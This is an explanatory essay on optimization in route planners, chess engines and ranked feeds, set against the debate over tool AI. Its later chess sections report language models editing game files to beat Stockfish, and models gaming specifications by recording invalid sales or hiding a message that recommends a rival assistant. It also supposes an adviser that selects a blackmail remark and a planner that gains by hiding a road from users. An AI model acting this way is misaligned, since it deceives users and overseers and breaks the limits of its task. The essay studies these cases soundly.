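Suppose nobody can drive faster than 120 km/h, or 2 km a minute, on these roads. In a straight line, B is 20 km from E, C is 14 km and D is 8 km, so reaching E takes at least 10 minutes from B, 7 from C and 4 from D. A* always picks the town with the lowest sum of time so far and estimated time to go. From A, the sum is 6 + 7 = 13 for C and 4 + 10 = 14 for B, so A* starts with C and finds D at 11 + 4 = 15. It then picks B, which leads to E at 14 + 0 = 14. E now has the lowest sum, so the search ends without continuing from D. The route through B is still the best one, because no route through D can take less than 15 minutes. This reasoning works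 as long as the estimate is never higher than the true time.

Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number w greater than 1, which pushes the search harder towards the destination. With w = 2, C scores 6 + 14 = 20 and B scores 4 + 20 = 24. The program picks C and finds D at 11 + 8 = 19, then picks D and finds E at 18. Since 18 is less than 24, it stops and returns A–C–D–E. It never examines the roads out of B, one of which is on the 14-minute route.

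The chosen route takes at most w times as long as the best one, provided the program reconsiders a town whenever it finds a quicker way there. Until the search ends, the waiting list contains some town on the best route that the program has reached in the shortest possible time, g. If h is the estimate for that town, its score is g + wh. This is at most w times the best route's time, because g + h is never more than that time. The program accepts a route to E only when no waiting town has a lower score, so the accepted route takes no longer than this limit. In the example the limit is 28 minutes, and the driver's route takes 18.

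All three methods use the same criterion and the same four routes. Dijkstra's algorithm and A* return the best route, which is 2 bits of selection, while weighted A* returns the second best, which is 1 bit. Yudkowsky's warning that a shortcut in the search can change the answer therefore applies to route planners too, but a short proof limits how much worse the route can be.

### Whether Google Maps maximizes anything

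To answer a single query, Google Maps has to combine distance, traffic and everything else into one number, because otherwise the search couldn't compare routes. Karnofsky's claim that it has "no single parameter it is trying to maximize" is therefore wrong for a single query. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), a study of route preferences by Google engineers, describes the path to serve as the one with the highest reward, where reward is negative cost.

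A commenter in the 2012 debate went further than Karnofsky and wrote that Google Maps doesn't optimize anything in a non-trivial sense, any more than a shovel does. However, a route planner compares routes after the driver enters a destination, while a shovel, like the bottle cap in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, compares nothing. According to Barnes and colleagues, Google can do part of the work in advance by calculating a weight for every road once, storing the results and preparing shortcuts through the network. A fast search still has to put the route together for each request.

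Karnofsky was right that the route search, like the bakery program, does not score what happens after it answers. Gwern Branwen challenged this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that Google Maps "is, of course, trying to maximize something—traffic & ad revenue". Gwern assumes that Google constantly runs A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of the app. Users also send back data about roads and traffic, so the app learns from conditions that its own advice has changed. Gwern therefore suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. The essay offers no evidence about which tests Google runs. If Google does keep whichever version people use most, it is also selecting among versions of the app, using users' behaviour as the criterion. This second selection could favour a display that makes journeys look shorter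 than they are, even though the route search never scores displays.

### Where the costs come from

The simplest way to rank routes is by predicted travel time, but many drivers don't take the fastest route. Barnes and colleagues measured how often a planner's top route exactly matched the one the driver took. Across the world, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. Ranking routes by a criterion learned from drivers' trips raised it to 49.6%.

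The learning method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. Suppose drivers on the five-town map keep choosing A–C–D–E although A–B–E is four minutes faster, perhaps because the road from B to E crosses a steep pass. The program finds the lowest-cost route under its current costs, A–B–E, and compares it with the drivers' trips. It then raises the cost of the roads that only its own route uses and lowers the cost of the roads that only the drivers use. Changing each of these roads by one minute is enough to reverse the order, because A–B–E then costs 16 and A–C–D–E costs 15.

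Barnes and colleagues assign probabilities to many routes instead of picking a single favourite. Their most accurate version assumes that drivers weigh all the alternatives for the next ten steps and follow the best route after that. The road graph has about 200 million nodes, and the training set has 110 million trips. The largest model has 360 million parameters, almost all of them corrections to individual links. Training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

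The paper reports a 15.9% improvement in matching car trips over the hand-tuned costs, and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, which the team could test only in nine metropolitan areas. Little of this gain came from the new algorithm, which beat the next-best learning method by only 0.4% for cars. Learning a correction for every link matters more, partly because it can compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a good road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the planner sent people down a long, narrow detour. The model learned from drivers' trips to correct for the error.

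A criterion learned this way is only a guess about what drivers want, because many different sets of costs would explain the same trips. Barnes and colleagues concede that their model will pick up some preferences that drivers do not have. The trips in their data also come from people who had navigation switched on. Many of those people were presumably following the app's earlier suggestions, so those suggestions probably helped to set its present costs. This feedback loop is mild because drivers can and do leave the suggested route.

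Google has also changed the quantity its route planner minimizes. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* describes a new default mode in Google Maps that minimizes a driver's own carbon dioxide emissions instead of travel time. Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* reports that fuel-efficient routing has avoided an estimated 2.9 million metric tons of greenhouse gases in the United States. The search method can stay the same, with only the numbers assigned to the roads changing.

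### Why the planner does not trick the driver

A route planner chooses among paths on a map that stays fixed during the search, whereas the bakery program that recommended 155 loaves chose among reports and scored each one by what the owner would do after reading it. The route A–B–E scores 14 whether or not the driver believes it or follows it. Because the score doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, a false statement cannot improve it, and the planner's options don't include statements anyway. A larger map or a faster search only gives the planner more routes to choose from.

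Karnofsky's example therefore supports his claim about trickery, but for a narrower reason than he gave. Google Maps wouldn't trick him because of the options it chooses among and what its score leaves out, even though it does maximize something. One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply saw nothing sinister in A* and thought the hard part was reducing the world to a network. Engineers can do that for roads, but nobody has done it for curing cancer.

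### A new road that slows everyone down

A planner that deceives nobody can still make a city's traffic worse. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey. His paradox can arise when drivers each take their own quickest route, with or without an app, but a good app makes that behaviour far more common.

Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End every morning, either through X or through Y. The road from Start to X is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from X to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the wide 45-minute road comes first, from Start to Y, and the narrow one runs from Y to End. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

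Now the city opens a link from X to Y that takes no time to drive. The narrow road to X takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while the wide road to Y takes 45. The narrow road from Y to End is likewise faster than the wide road from X to End. Each driver's quickest route is therefore Start–X–Y–End, whatever the others do. When everyone takes it, the journey lasts 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to either of the old routes would take a driver 85 minutes, so nobody does. The new link adds 1,000 hours to the drivers' total travel time every morning.

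If 4,000 drivers each ask a route planner, it gives 4,000 correct answers. The score for each query leaves out the delay that one more car causes the others. On a narrow road with 4,000 cars, that delay is a hundredth of a minute for each car, or 40 minutes in total.

A planner could count this delay when it chooses routes. On a narrow road with T cars, a driver's own time is T/100 minutes and the delay to others adds up to another T/100, so the planner would count 2T/100 minutes for the road. It would then send 2,250 cars down each narrow road, the point at which this total equals 45. Five hundred drivers would use the link and take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 would take 67.5. The average would be about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the city opened the link.

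But this planner would put 3,500 drivers on routes that take 22.5 minutes longer than one it could have shown them. If it listed the alternatives honestly, many of those drivers would switch. Suppose engineers also let the program choose what to display and scored it on the city's total driving time. Hiding the link would then improve its score, even if nobody had decided that it should mislead people. The new criterion would be better for the city than the old one, but it would also reward the program for misleading its users.

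### What navigation apps do to traffic

Directions are meant to be followed, and Gwern argued that when countless people follow them, they become "appendages" of the tool and change the traffic that it reports. In Gwern's view, this can make driving in an area much worse, either through errors or because the app optimizes for one driver at a time, as in Braess's example. A commenter in 2012 had imagined the same problem with career advice. A program that advised one schoolchild would be harmless, but if it told too many of them to become doctors, the job would lose its value.

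*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) tested this idea in simulation. It combined GPS data on where people travel with route recommendations from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed them. In every city and with every service, higher adoption concentrated the recommended routes on fewer roads. The services reduced emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but as adoption grew, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase. The simulation could compare levels of adoption that nobody could impose on a city, but it can't show how real drivers respond.

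The best field evidence comes from an experiment Google ran on its own planner in ten large American cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). In each city, the team penalized roughly 100 regularly congested road segments in the route search, so the planner tended to choose another route when one took about as long. For six months, the team alternated between the altered and the normal planner on consecutive days, applying each to the whole city. Comparing individual drivers on the same day would have missed the effect of their detours on everyone else.

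The altered planner changed fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all the affected roads, including those that received the extra cars. Drivers who did not use Google Maps also benefited. The effect is small, but it shows that adjusting how a route planner weighs roads changes traffic for a whole city, and that the normal planner could be improved. The experiment did not compare a city with navigation apps to one without them, so we can't tell from it whether such apps do more good than harm.

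Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes a report by SFGate, a San Francisco news site, that speeds rose by about 4.6% where the research team targeted highways, as in Los Angeles. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, warned that too much success would encourage more people to drive and cancel the gains. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers it rerouted. Anyone who objects to that has a complaint against the company's engineers, who chose the aim and the method, because the planner only added up the weights they had set.

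Braess's traffic jam differs from the earlier cases because no one chose it. It still isn't agent-like risk, because it pushes events away from the planner's criterion. The planner scores routes by time, and the jam makes every route slower. The jam comes from an effect that the score leaves out, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. To exploit its effect on drivers, a system would have to predict how they respond and score its answers by the result, as in the hidden link example.

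### When the map is wrong

In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers down a single-track country road, and that residents of three villages in Perthshire could no longer leave their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. The search may have worked correctly. If the five-town map wrongly lists the road from B to E as closed, Dijkstra's algorithm returns A–C–D–E, which is the right answer for that map.

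The planner made matters worse by giving the same detour to everyone who asked, because a single-track road can easily take one driver but not a crowd. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (2025) describes the general problem for self-driving cars. Dijkstra's algorithm and A* are optimal on a map that doesn't change, but if all vehicles independently choose the same way round an obstacle, the detour becomes the next bottleneck.

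Listing a missing road as open is more dangerous than listing an open road as closed. If a flood carries away a bridge and the map still gives it a travel time of one minute, the bridge stays in the search and looks like an excellent shortcut, whereas a road wrongly marked as closed drops out. A search for the shortest total time tends to pick roads whose listed times are too low, so the planner may send people to the river more often than a random choice of route would. A driver could die there even though the program deceived no one and gained nothing. The remedy is to correct the map and put a barrier across the road.

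## Chess engines

A chess engine works like a route planner, except that an opponent chooses every second step. Engines are far better at chess than any person, which makes them a good test of whether strong optimization is dangerous by itself.

### How an engine picks a move

Starting from the position on the board, the engine works out its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. This produces a tree whose branches are moves and whose *leaves* are the positions where the engine stops looking ahead. Few leaves are checkmates, so an evaluation function estimates how good each one is. Scores are traditionally measured in pawns, and a positive score means White stands better.

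The engine then carries the scores back up the tree. Where it is White's turn, it takes the highest score. Where it is Black's turn, it takes the lowest, on the assumption that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. This procedure is called *minimax*. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
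| A | +0.3, +1.1, +0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | −3.0, +5.0, +6.0 | −3.0 |
| C | +0.8, +0.6, +0.9 | +0.6 |

Move B is a bluff. Two of Black's replies lose at least a rook, but the third wins a piece. Minimax chooses C, which guarantees White 0.6, even though B leads to the best leaf in the tree.

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same move while evaluating fewer leaves. The engine keeps track of alpha, the score White can already be sure of, and beta, the lowest score Black can already hold White to. Going through the table from left to right, it evaluates all three replies to A and sets alpha to 0.3. The first reply to B sets beta to −3.0. B can't be worth more than that, which is already below alpha, so the engine skips the other two replies. It needs all three replies to C, so it evaluates 7 leaves instead of 9. If it had started with C, alpha would have been 0.6 and a single reply would have ruled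 out each of the other moves, so it would have evaluated only 5 leaves.

Move order matters much more in a deeper tree. With 36 moves in every position, a search four half-moves deep has 36⁴ = 1,679,616 leaves. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta evaluates only 2 × 36² − 1 = 2,591 of them. The computer scientist John McCarthy recommended the method in 1956 to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but Bernstein was unconvinced.

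According to the FAQ for Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second would get only 8 to 10 half-moves deep if it searched every line. Modern engines therefore also drop moves that merely look bad, and search forcing moves such as checks more deeply. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move, which works out to roughly 640 million positions. Unlike alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can change the answer. According to the FAQ, Stockfish misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find. Unlike weighted A*, chess engines have no proven limit on how much worse their choice can be than the best one.

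### The strongest engines in 2026

Stockfish won its 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between engines, in April 2026. It beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59 to 41 in the 100-game final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Other strong contenders included Leela Chess Zero, Torch, PlentyChess and Integral.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search with a small neural network as its evaluation function. Its developers wrote that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and that it can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, and a 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56%.

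Leela Chess Zero searches far fewer positions with a much larger network, and grows its tree unevenly. For each move, it stores the average result so far (Q), the network's initial guess of how promising the move is (P), and the number of visits (N). As Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, explains, each new visit goes to the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where c is a constant. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores about 0.26. A neglected move with Q = 0, P = 0.1 and 4 visits scores 0.40, so the search tries that one next. When its budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The two designs are not entirely separate, since a Leela network rescored the hundreds of billions of positions on which the developers of Stockfish trained version 19.

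Both engines search explicitly for moves that score well, so they are optimizers under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. They also make very narrow choices. Finding the one best move among 32 legal moves in each of 40 positions would take 40 × 5 = 200 bits of selection, compared with 10 bits for the search through 1,024 flights.

Strength alone does not make a program dangerous. Stockfish is extremely strong at chess, but it is not dangerous because it chooses only among legal chess moves. A faster computer lets it look deeper into the consequences of those moves but does not give it other options.

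### Analysis and play

The same engine can analyze a position, showing a player the scores of one or more moves and the predicted continuation, or play a game by making its top move on the board. This is Karnofsky's distinction between reporting an action and executing it, and in chess it takes very little code to go from one to the other. In Lucidar's *How to use Stockfish in command line*, the engine prints a line for each depth it has searched, with a score and a sequence of moves, and then a line naming the best move. A chess website can display that move or play it, and the search is the same either way.

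Stockfish can list several scored moves, as Karnofsky wanted a tool to do, but this slightly weakens its play. According to its FAQ, users who want the strongest move should ask for only one, because scoring the others takes up some of the engine's computation.

The main difference during a game is that the engine moves again after each reply, so it has to deal with whatever the opponent does, and mistakes carry over into later positions. *Selection vs Control* gives this as an example of a controller with a selection process inside. Demski thought that search is the best known way to build a powerful controller, and that a controller built this way is clearly "agent-like". The search itself can also be called a controller. Demski observed that a good search algorithm has to direct its own effort, because every evaluation takes computing time. Leela's formula does this by choosing which position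 to visit next.

An engine playing a game therefore has the structure of an agent, but this does not create agent-like risk. A legal move can lose the game but does no harm away from the board, so nobody needs to approve the engine's moves one by one.

Cheats use analysis mode to get moves for games in which engines are forbidden, and those games then go much as they would if the engine were playing. The scores can also mislead honest users. In current versions of Stockfish, a score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, but according to the FAQ, the developers calibrated this on games between two copies of Stockfish. A club player who chooses the highest-scoring move may reach a position that only an engine could win.

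### An answer that nobody can check by reading

In the small tree, one sentence can explain the engine's choice: Black can hold A to 0.3 and B to −3.0, but C is worth at least 0.6. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives an example that no sentence can explain in this way, a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue. The only full explanation is a search tree of billions of move sequences, ending in positions that a formula has rated.

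Such an answer has a minimum length. Proving that one move is best, given the leaf scores, takes at least as many leaves as a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search examines. That is 5 in the small tree and 2,591 in the tree with four half-moves. With ten half-moves and 36 options each time, it is about 121 million. Engines instead display a single line of best play, which is easy to read but omits the other replies.

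Players get round this by testing the engine's recommendations. If a pawn move looks absurd, they can repeatedly try what they think is the refutation and see how the engine replies. This doesn't make the original search readable, but it lets them check the parts they doubt. They can test freely because a bad line on an analysis board does no harm, whereas trying an unexplained treatment plan on a patient could.

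### Engines that play for human mistakes

Minimax assumes that the opponent finds the best reply. This is sensible in an even game, but not when a much stronger player starts with fewer pieces, an arrangement called *giving odds*. An engine that starts without its queen is losing after every move if the opponent plays well. To win, it has to choose moves that a person is likely to answer badly.

Several programmers working independently of the main Leela project have built odds engines from its standard engine and networks. These engines play on the chess site Lichess and include a model of a weaker opponent. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on games against an engine that imitates strong human play. A contributor to the odds engines wrote in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that this allows the search to look for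 "moves that humans likely miss".

The search can undo this work. As ordinary tree search visits a position more often, it gives more and more of the opponent's visits to the strongest reply, until the simulated opponent plays like an engine. Joshi's method, search-contempt, freezes the opponent's choices after a few visits. Suppose the first ten visits to B in the small tree were split 2, 4 and 4 among the three replies. If the search keeps those proportions, B averages 0.2 × (−3) + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.8. B, the bluff, is now the top choice, well ahead of C, where no reply gives White more than 0.9. Ordinary search would move nearly all the visits to the first reply, and B's average would fall towards −3.0.

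Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent and reported these win rates:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain amount of computing power, ordinary search got worse because it was optimizing harder against an opponent different from the one it faced. With search-contempt, more computing power kept improving play. Joshi credits the method with a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online.

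In a 31-game match against human players in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela started each game without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine played at blitz speed. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again without a rook, the engine won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

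In early 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela bots on his home computers, offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to beat a version that gives up its queen for a knight over 30 blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20 to 14. Xiong said that practice against the queen-odds version had helped a good deal. Short time limits favour the engine, and Kaufman expected its results to get worse with each extra minute. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance was about 600 Elo points lower than in blitz, although its opponents there were also much weaker.

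The moves that produce these results are often poor by ordinary standards. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows the engine retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position, and steering into strange pawn structures that few people have studied. The article compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but throwing paper wins more often against someone who always throws rock. Always throwing paper is also easy to exploit, which may explain why practice helped Xiong. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has followed the odds engines, wrote that finding the best moves matters much less in these games than keeping up the tension.

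An odds engine, like the bakery program that reported 155 loaves, chooses an output for its effect on a person whose errors it predicts. But the engine's outputs are moves, which can't be false, and a chess player expects traps and can see every piece, whereas the bakery owner relied on the report being true.

In analysis mode, however, a website that presented an odds engine's choices as the best moves in a position would mislead its users. They would see B at the top of the list with a score of 3.8, even though an opponent who found the right reply would win a piece. The engine would be doing what its developers built it to do, but users would think its scores evaluated the position when they actually predict an opponent's mistakes.

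### An adviser that may suggest anything

One task in a 2022 forum discussion of whether difficult tasks require dangerous plans was to beat a grandmaster at chess. It came from a list by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A commenter imagined using an AI that only answers questions and asking it for the plan most likely to succeed. A complete plan would be far too long because it would have to cover every possible reply. A practical answer would be to open with the queen's pawn, see what the grandmaster does and ask again. The AI would then already be choosing the moves, with the user carrying them out.

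The commenter then pointed out that the user could lose for reasons other than weak moves, such as having a heart attack or becoming overconfident and ignoring the advice. A search for the plan most likely to win would take such risks into account, and might recommend asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would infer that somebody knew about his affair and would reveal it if he won, so he would try to lose as gracefully as he could.

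This adviser remains in tool mode throughout. It prints a sentence, and the user decides whether to say it. But the user's approval provides no protection, because the remark sounds like small talk. Someone who has won several games by playing pawn moves they didn't understand would have little reason to question a remark whose purpose they didn't understand.

Even a tiny advantage is enough for the remark to be selected. Suppose that good moves alone win 990 games in 1,000, and that adding the veiled threat raises this to 995. A program that returns the highest-scoring plan will choose the threat, because it scores plans by wins and gives no weight to blackmail. The example depends on strong assumptions, since the program must know about the affair and predict the grandmaster's reaction, which no chess engine can do.

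Another participant accepted that a more agentic system would do better, but denied that a system has to be agentic to play very well. Chess supports this reply, because programmers have long known how to specify a search that beats grandmasters, even though beating one is extremely hard for people. In the invented figures above, a program that can only suggest legal moves wins 99% of its games and cannot blackmail anyone. We therefore learn little about strong chess play from the thought experiment, but it does illustrate the risk of letting a program choose from everything a person might say when it only needs to choose moves.

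### Language models that changed the board

A real experiment came close to this in 2025. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, asked language models to beat Stockfish, which was far too strong for them. The models could access the files that recorded the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 edited the position or other files in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing. All three are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar tricks only after an explicit hint that normal play would fail.

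Stockfish was by far the stronger optimizer of chess moves in these games, and it did not cheat. Its code searches only among legal moves, so it could not overwrite a file. The language models were worse at chess but had more options, including commands that changed the game itself. They were instructed to win, and editing the board nominally achieved that.

The set-up made cheating more likely than in ordinary use, because honest play conflicted directly with the stated goal. The experiment also doesn't show that the models listed and scored their options. A language model can produce a command without any separate search, and may have learned during training that such shortcuts work.

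Later work supports the idea that training plays a part. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered the chess study too narrow because it used a single toy setting. They built eight others, five of them unrelated to coding. *Specification gaming* means scoring well through an action that the developers or users did not intend. In one setting, a model that had missed its sales quota could record invalid sales, and in another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a better assistant.

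Every model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least. The team also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Giving models more time to reason raised the rate slightly on average, but the effect varied by setting.

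Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of the task and allowing it to give up each reduced the gaming substantially, but neither eliminated it. A chess engine doesn't need an instruction to obey the rules, because its programmers limited it to legal moves. A language model can still take an action it has been told not to take, so the effect of the instruction depends on how reliably the model follows it.

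## Search engines and ranked feeds

Karnofsky's list of existing tools included Google Search, which ranks the best candidates from billions of pages and leaves the reader to pick one. The order matters because most people look only at the top results. Unlike a chess engine's output, the order also depends partly on what readers did with earlier lists.

### Words and links

Early web search engines mostly compared the words of a query with the words on each page, so a page could climb the list by repeating a popular phrase. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described a further source of evidence, the links between pages. Their measure, PageRank, imagines a reader who follows a random link from each page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a page at random. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it. In a web of N pages,

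PR(p) = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × Σ PR(q) / L(q),

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q.

Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Solving the three equations gives 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A has only one incoming link but scores almost as high as C, because C links only to A.

Neither the word match nor PageRank depends on how the searcher reacts to the list, so the engine cannot raise a page's score by showing it to someone. Site owners did react to the rankings, by trading and selling links to raise their pages' scores, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

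### Reordering by clicks

Clicks supply a second round of scoring, and an antitrust case made Google's use of them public. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted in its remedies decision. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court as saying that Google records which link a person clicks after a query, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they come back. The court called user data "a critical input" at every stage of the search process. A ranking system named Navboost trains on 13 months of this data, which the court equated to more than 17 years of data at Microsoft's Bing.

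The judge was concerned about competition, because a rival with fewer users has fewer clicks to learn from. But learning from clicks also creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the world that supplies its later inputs. People can click only on results the engine shows them, and they click more on the ones it shows first.

Suppose two pages, P and Q, explain equally well how to descale a kettle, and a thousand people a day search for advice. Whichever page is listed first gets 300 clicks a day, and the other gets 100. The engine ranks the pages by their total clicks so far. On the first morning they are tied, so the engine orders them alphabetically and puts P on top. By evening P has 300 clicks and Q has 100, so P stays on top. After thirty days the totals are 9,000 and 3,000, which makes P look three times as good.

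Suppose Q's author now rewrites the page so that it attracts 50% more clicks in either position. Q gets 150 clicks a day in second place and would get 450 in first. P still gets 300, so its lead keeps growing and the engine keeps ranking the worse page first. If an engineer swapped the two for a day, P would still have a large enough lead to return to first place the next morning. The engine and its users together recover from a disturbance, as Flint's optimizing systems do, though nobody aimed for the state they return to.

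The engine can correct for this by measuring how many of a page's clicks are due to its position. For a fair comparison, it could put Q first for 100 of the 1,000 searchers. About 45 of them would click it, compared with 30 of every 100 shown P first. Google's record of how quickly people return to the results also helps distinguish clicks that satisfied the reader from those that didn't, but it provides no information about pages that people never open.

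In this example, the loop distorts the engine's record of people's tastes but doesn't change the tastes themselves. The harm is that people see a slightly worse page about kettles.

### Search order and undecided voters

The order of results can also affect what people think. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-author Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first, Californians researched the candidates in an Australian election on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but some saw those favouring one candidate at the top, while others saw the opposite order or a mixture. Epstein and Robertson reported that a biased order could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that many people did not notice the bias. On their measure, a shift of 20% means a candidate with 50 supporters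 before the search has 60 afterwards.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiments as evidence that displayed content can change preferences. Critics accepted the laboratory effect more readily than its extension to real elections. The Californians knew little about the Australian candidates, had a single source of information, and stated their preferences straight after reading. Voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, newspapers and the candidates. Epstein's later estimate that Google had moved at least 2.6 million votes in the 2016 US presidential election drew much heavier criticism, because it extrapolated from these experiments and from the searches of 95 people.

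The researchers chose the biased order themselves, so their experiments test how much an order can steer people. They don't test whether a ranking program would produce such an order without anyone asking for one, which depends on the ranking criterion.

### Scoring the reader's response

Social media feeds select posts mainly by how they predict a person will respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms builds its feed. When somebody opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It predicts how long the person would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. It then sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest totals to the phone. If 16 videos are chosen from 4 million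 candidates, or 1 in 250,000, each one reflects about 18 bits of selection.

The order of a feed depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the program predicts a 20% chance that a reader likes a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that the reader replies to it. For a stranger's insult to the reader's political party, the chances are 2% and 5%. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 3, the photo scores 0.23 and the insult 0.17. If a reply counts 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the insult 0.52. With the same predictions, the insult ranks first whenever a reply counts more than 4.5 times as much as a like.

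Unlike a route planner, an engagement feed predicts how a person will react to what it displays. One of the two readings of Karnofsky's pseudocode involves this kind of prediction, and the bakery program reported 155 loaves because it predicted in this way.

Karnofsky's safeguard is also weaker for feeds, where reporting an option and carrying it out are nearly the same thing. Someone who gets a list of search results or a suggested route can consider it before acting, but the video platform starts playing the first video as soon as the app opens, before the viewer can judge it.

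### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with the site's other option, the newest tweets from accounts a person follows (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each method would have shown to each of 806 American users. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which method had picked each one.

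The ranked tweets were angrier than the newest ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. They left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Readers rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so the criterion was working as its designers intended, even though the political tweets it selected did not match what users said they wanted.

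Milli and colleagues also tried a different criterion. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This version contained less anger, more happiness and fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility removed much of this problem, but it added a value that the readers had not expressed. Because there were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, the test gives little evidence about what either criterion would select from millions.

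A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found a similar mismatch on X (formerly Twitter). According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), 715 American users completed a questionnaire about their basic values and let a browser extension record their feeds. The recommended feed tended to favour posts that conflicted with the user's own values, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, relays the researchers' suggested explanation that people reply to posts they dislike. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that the algorithm learns from these fairly rare but intense reactions and then supplies more posts like them.

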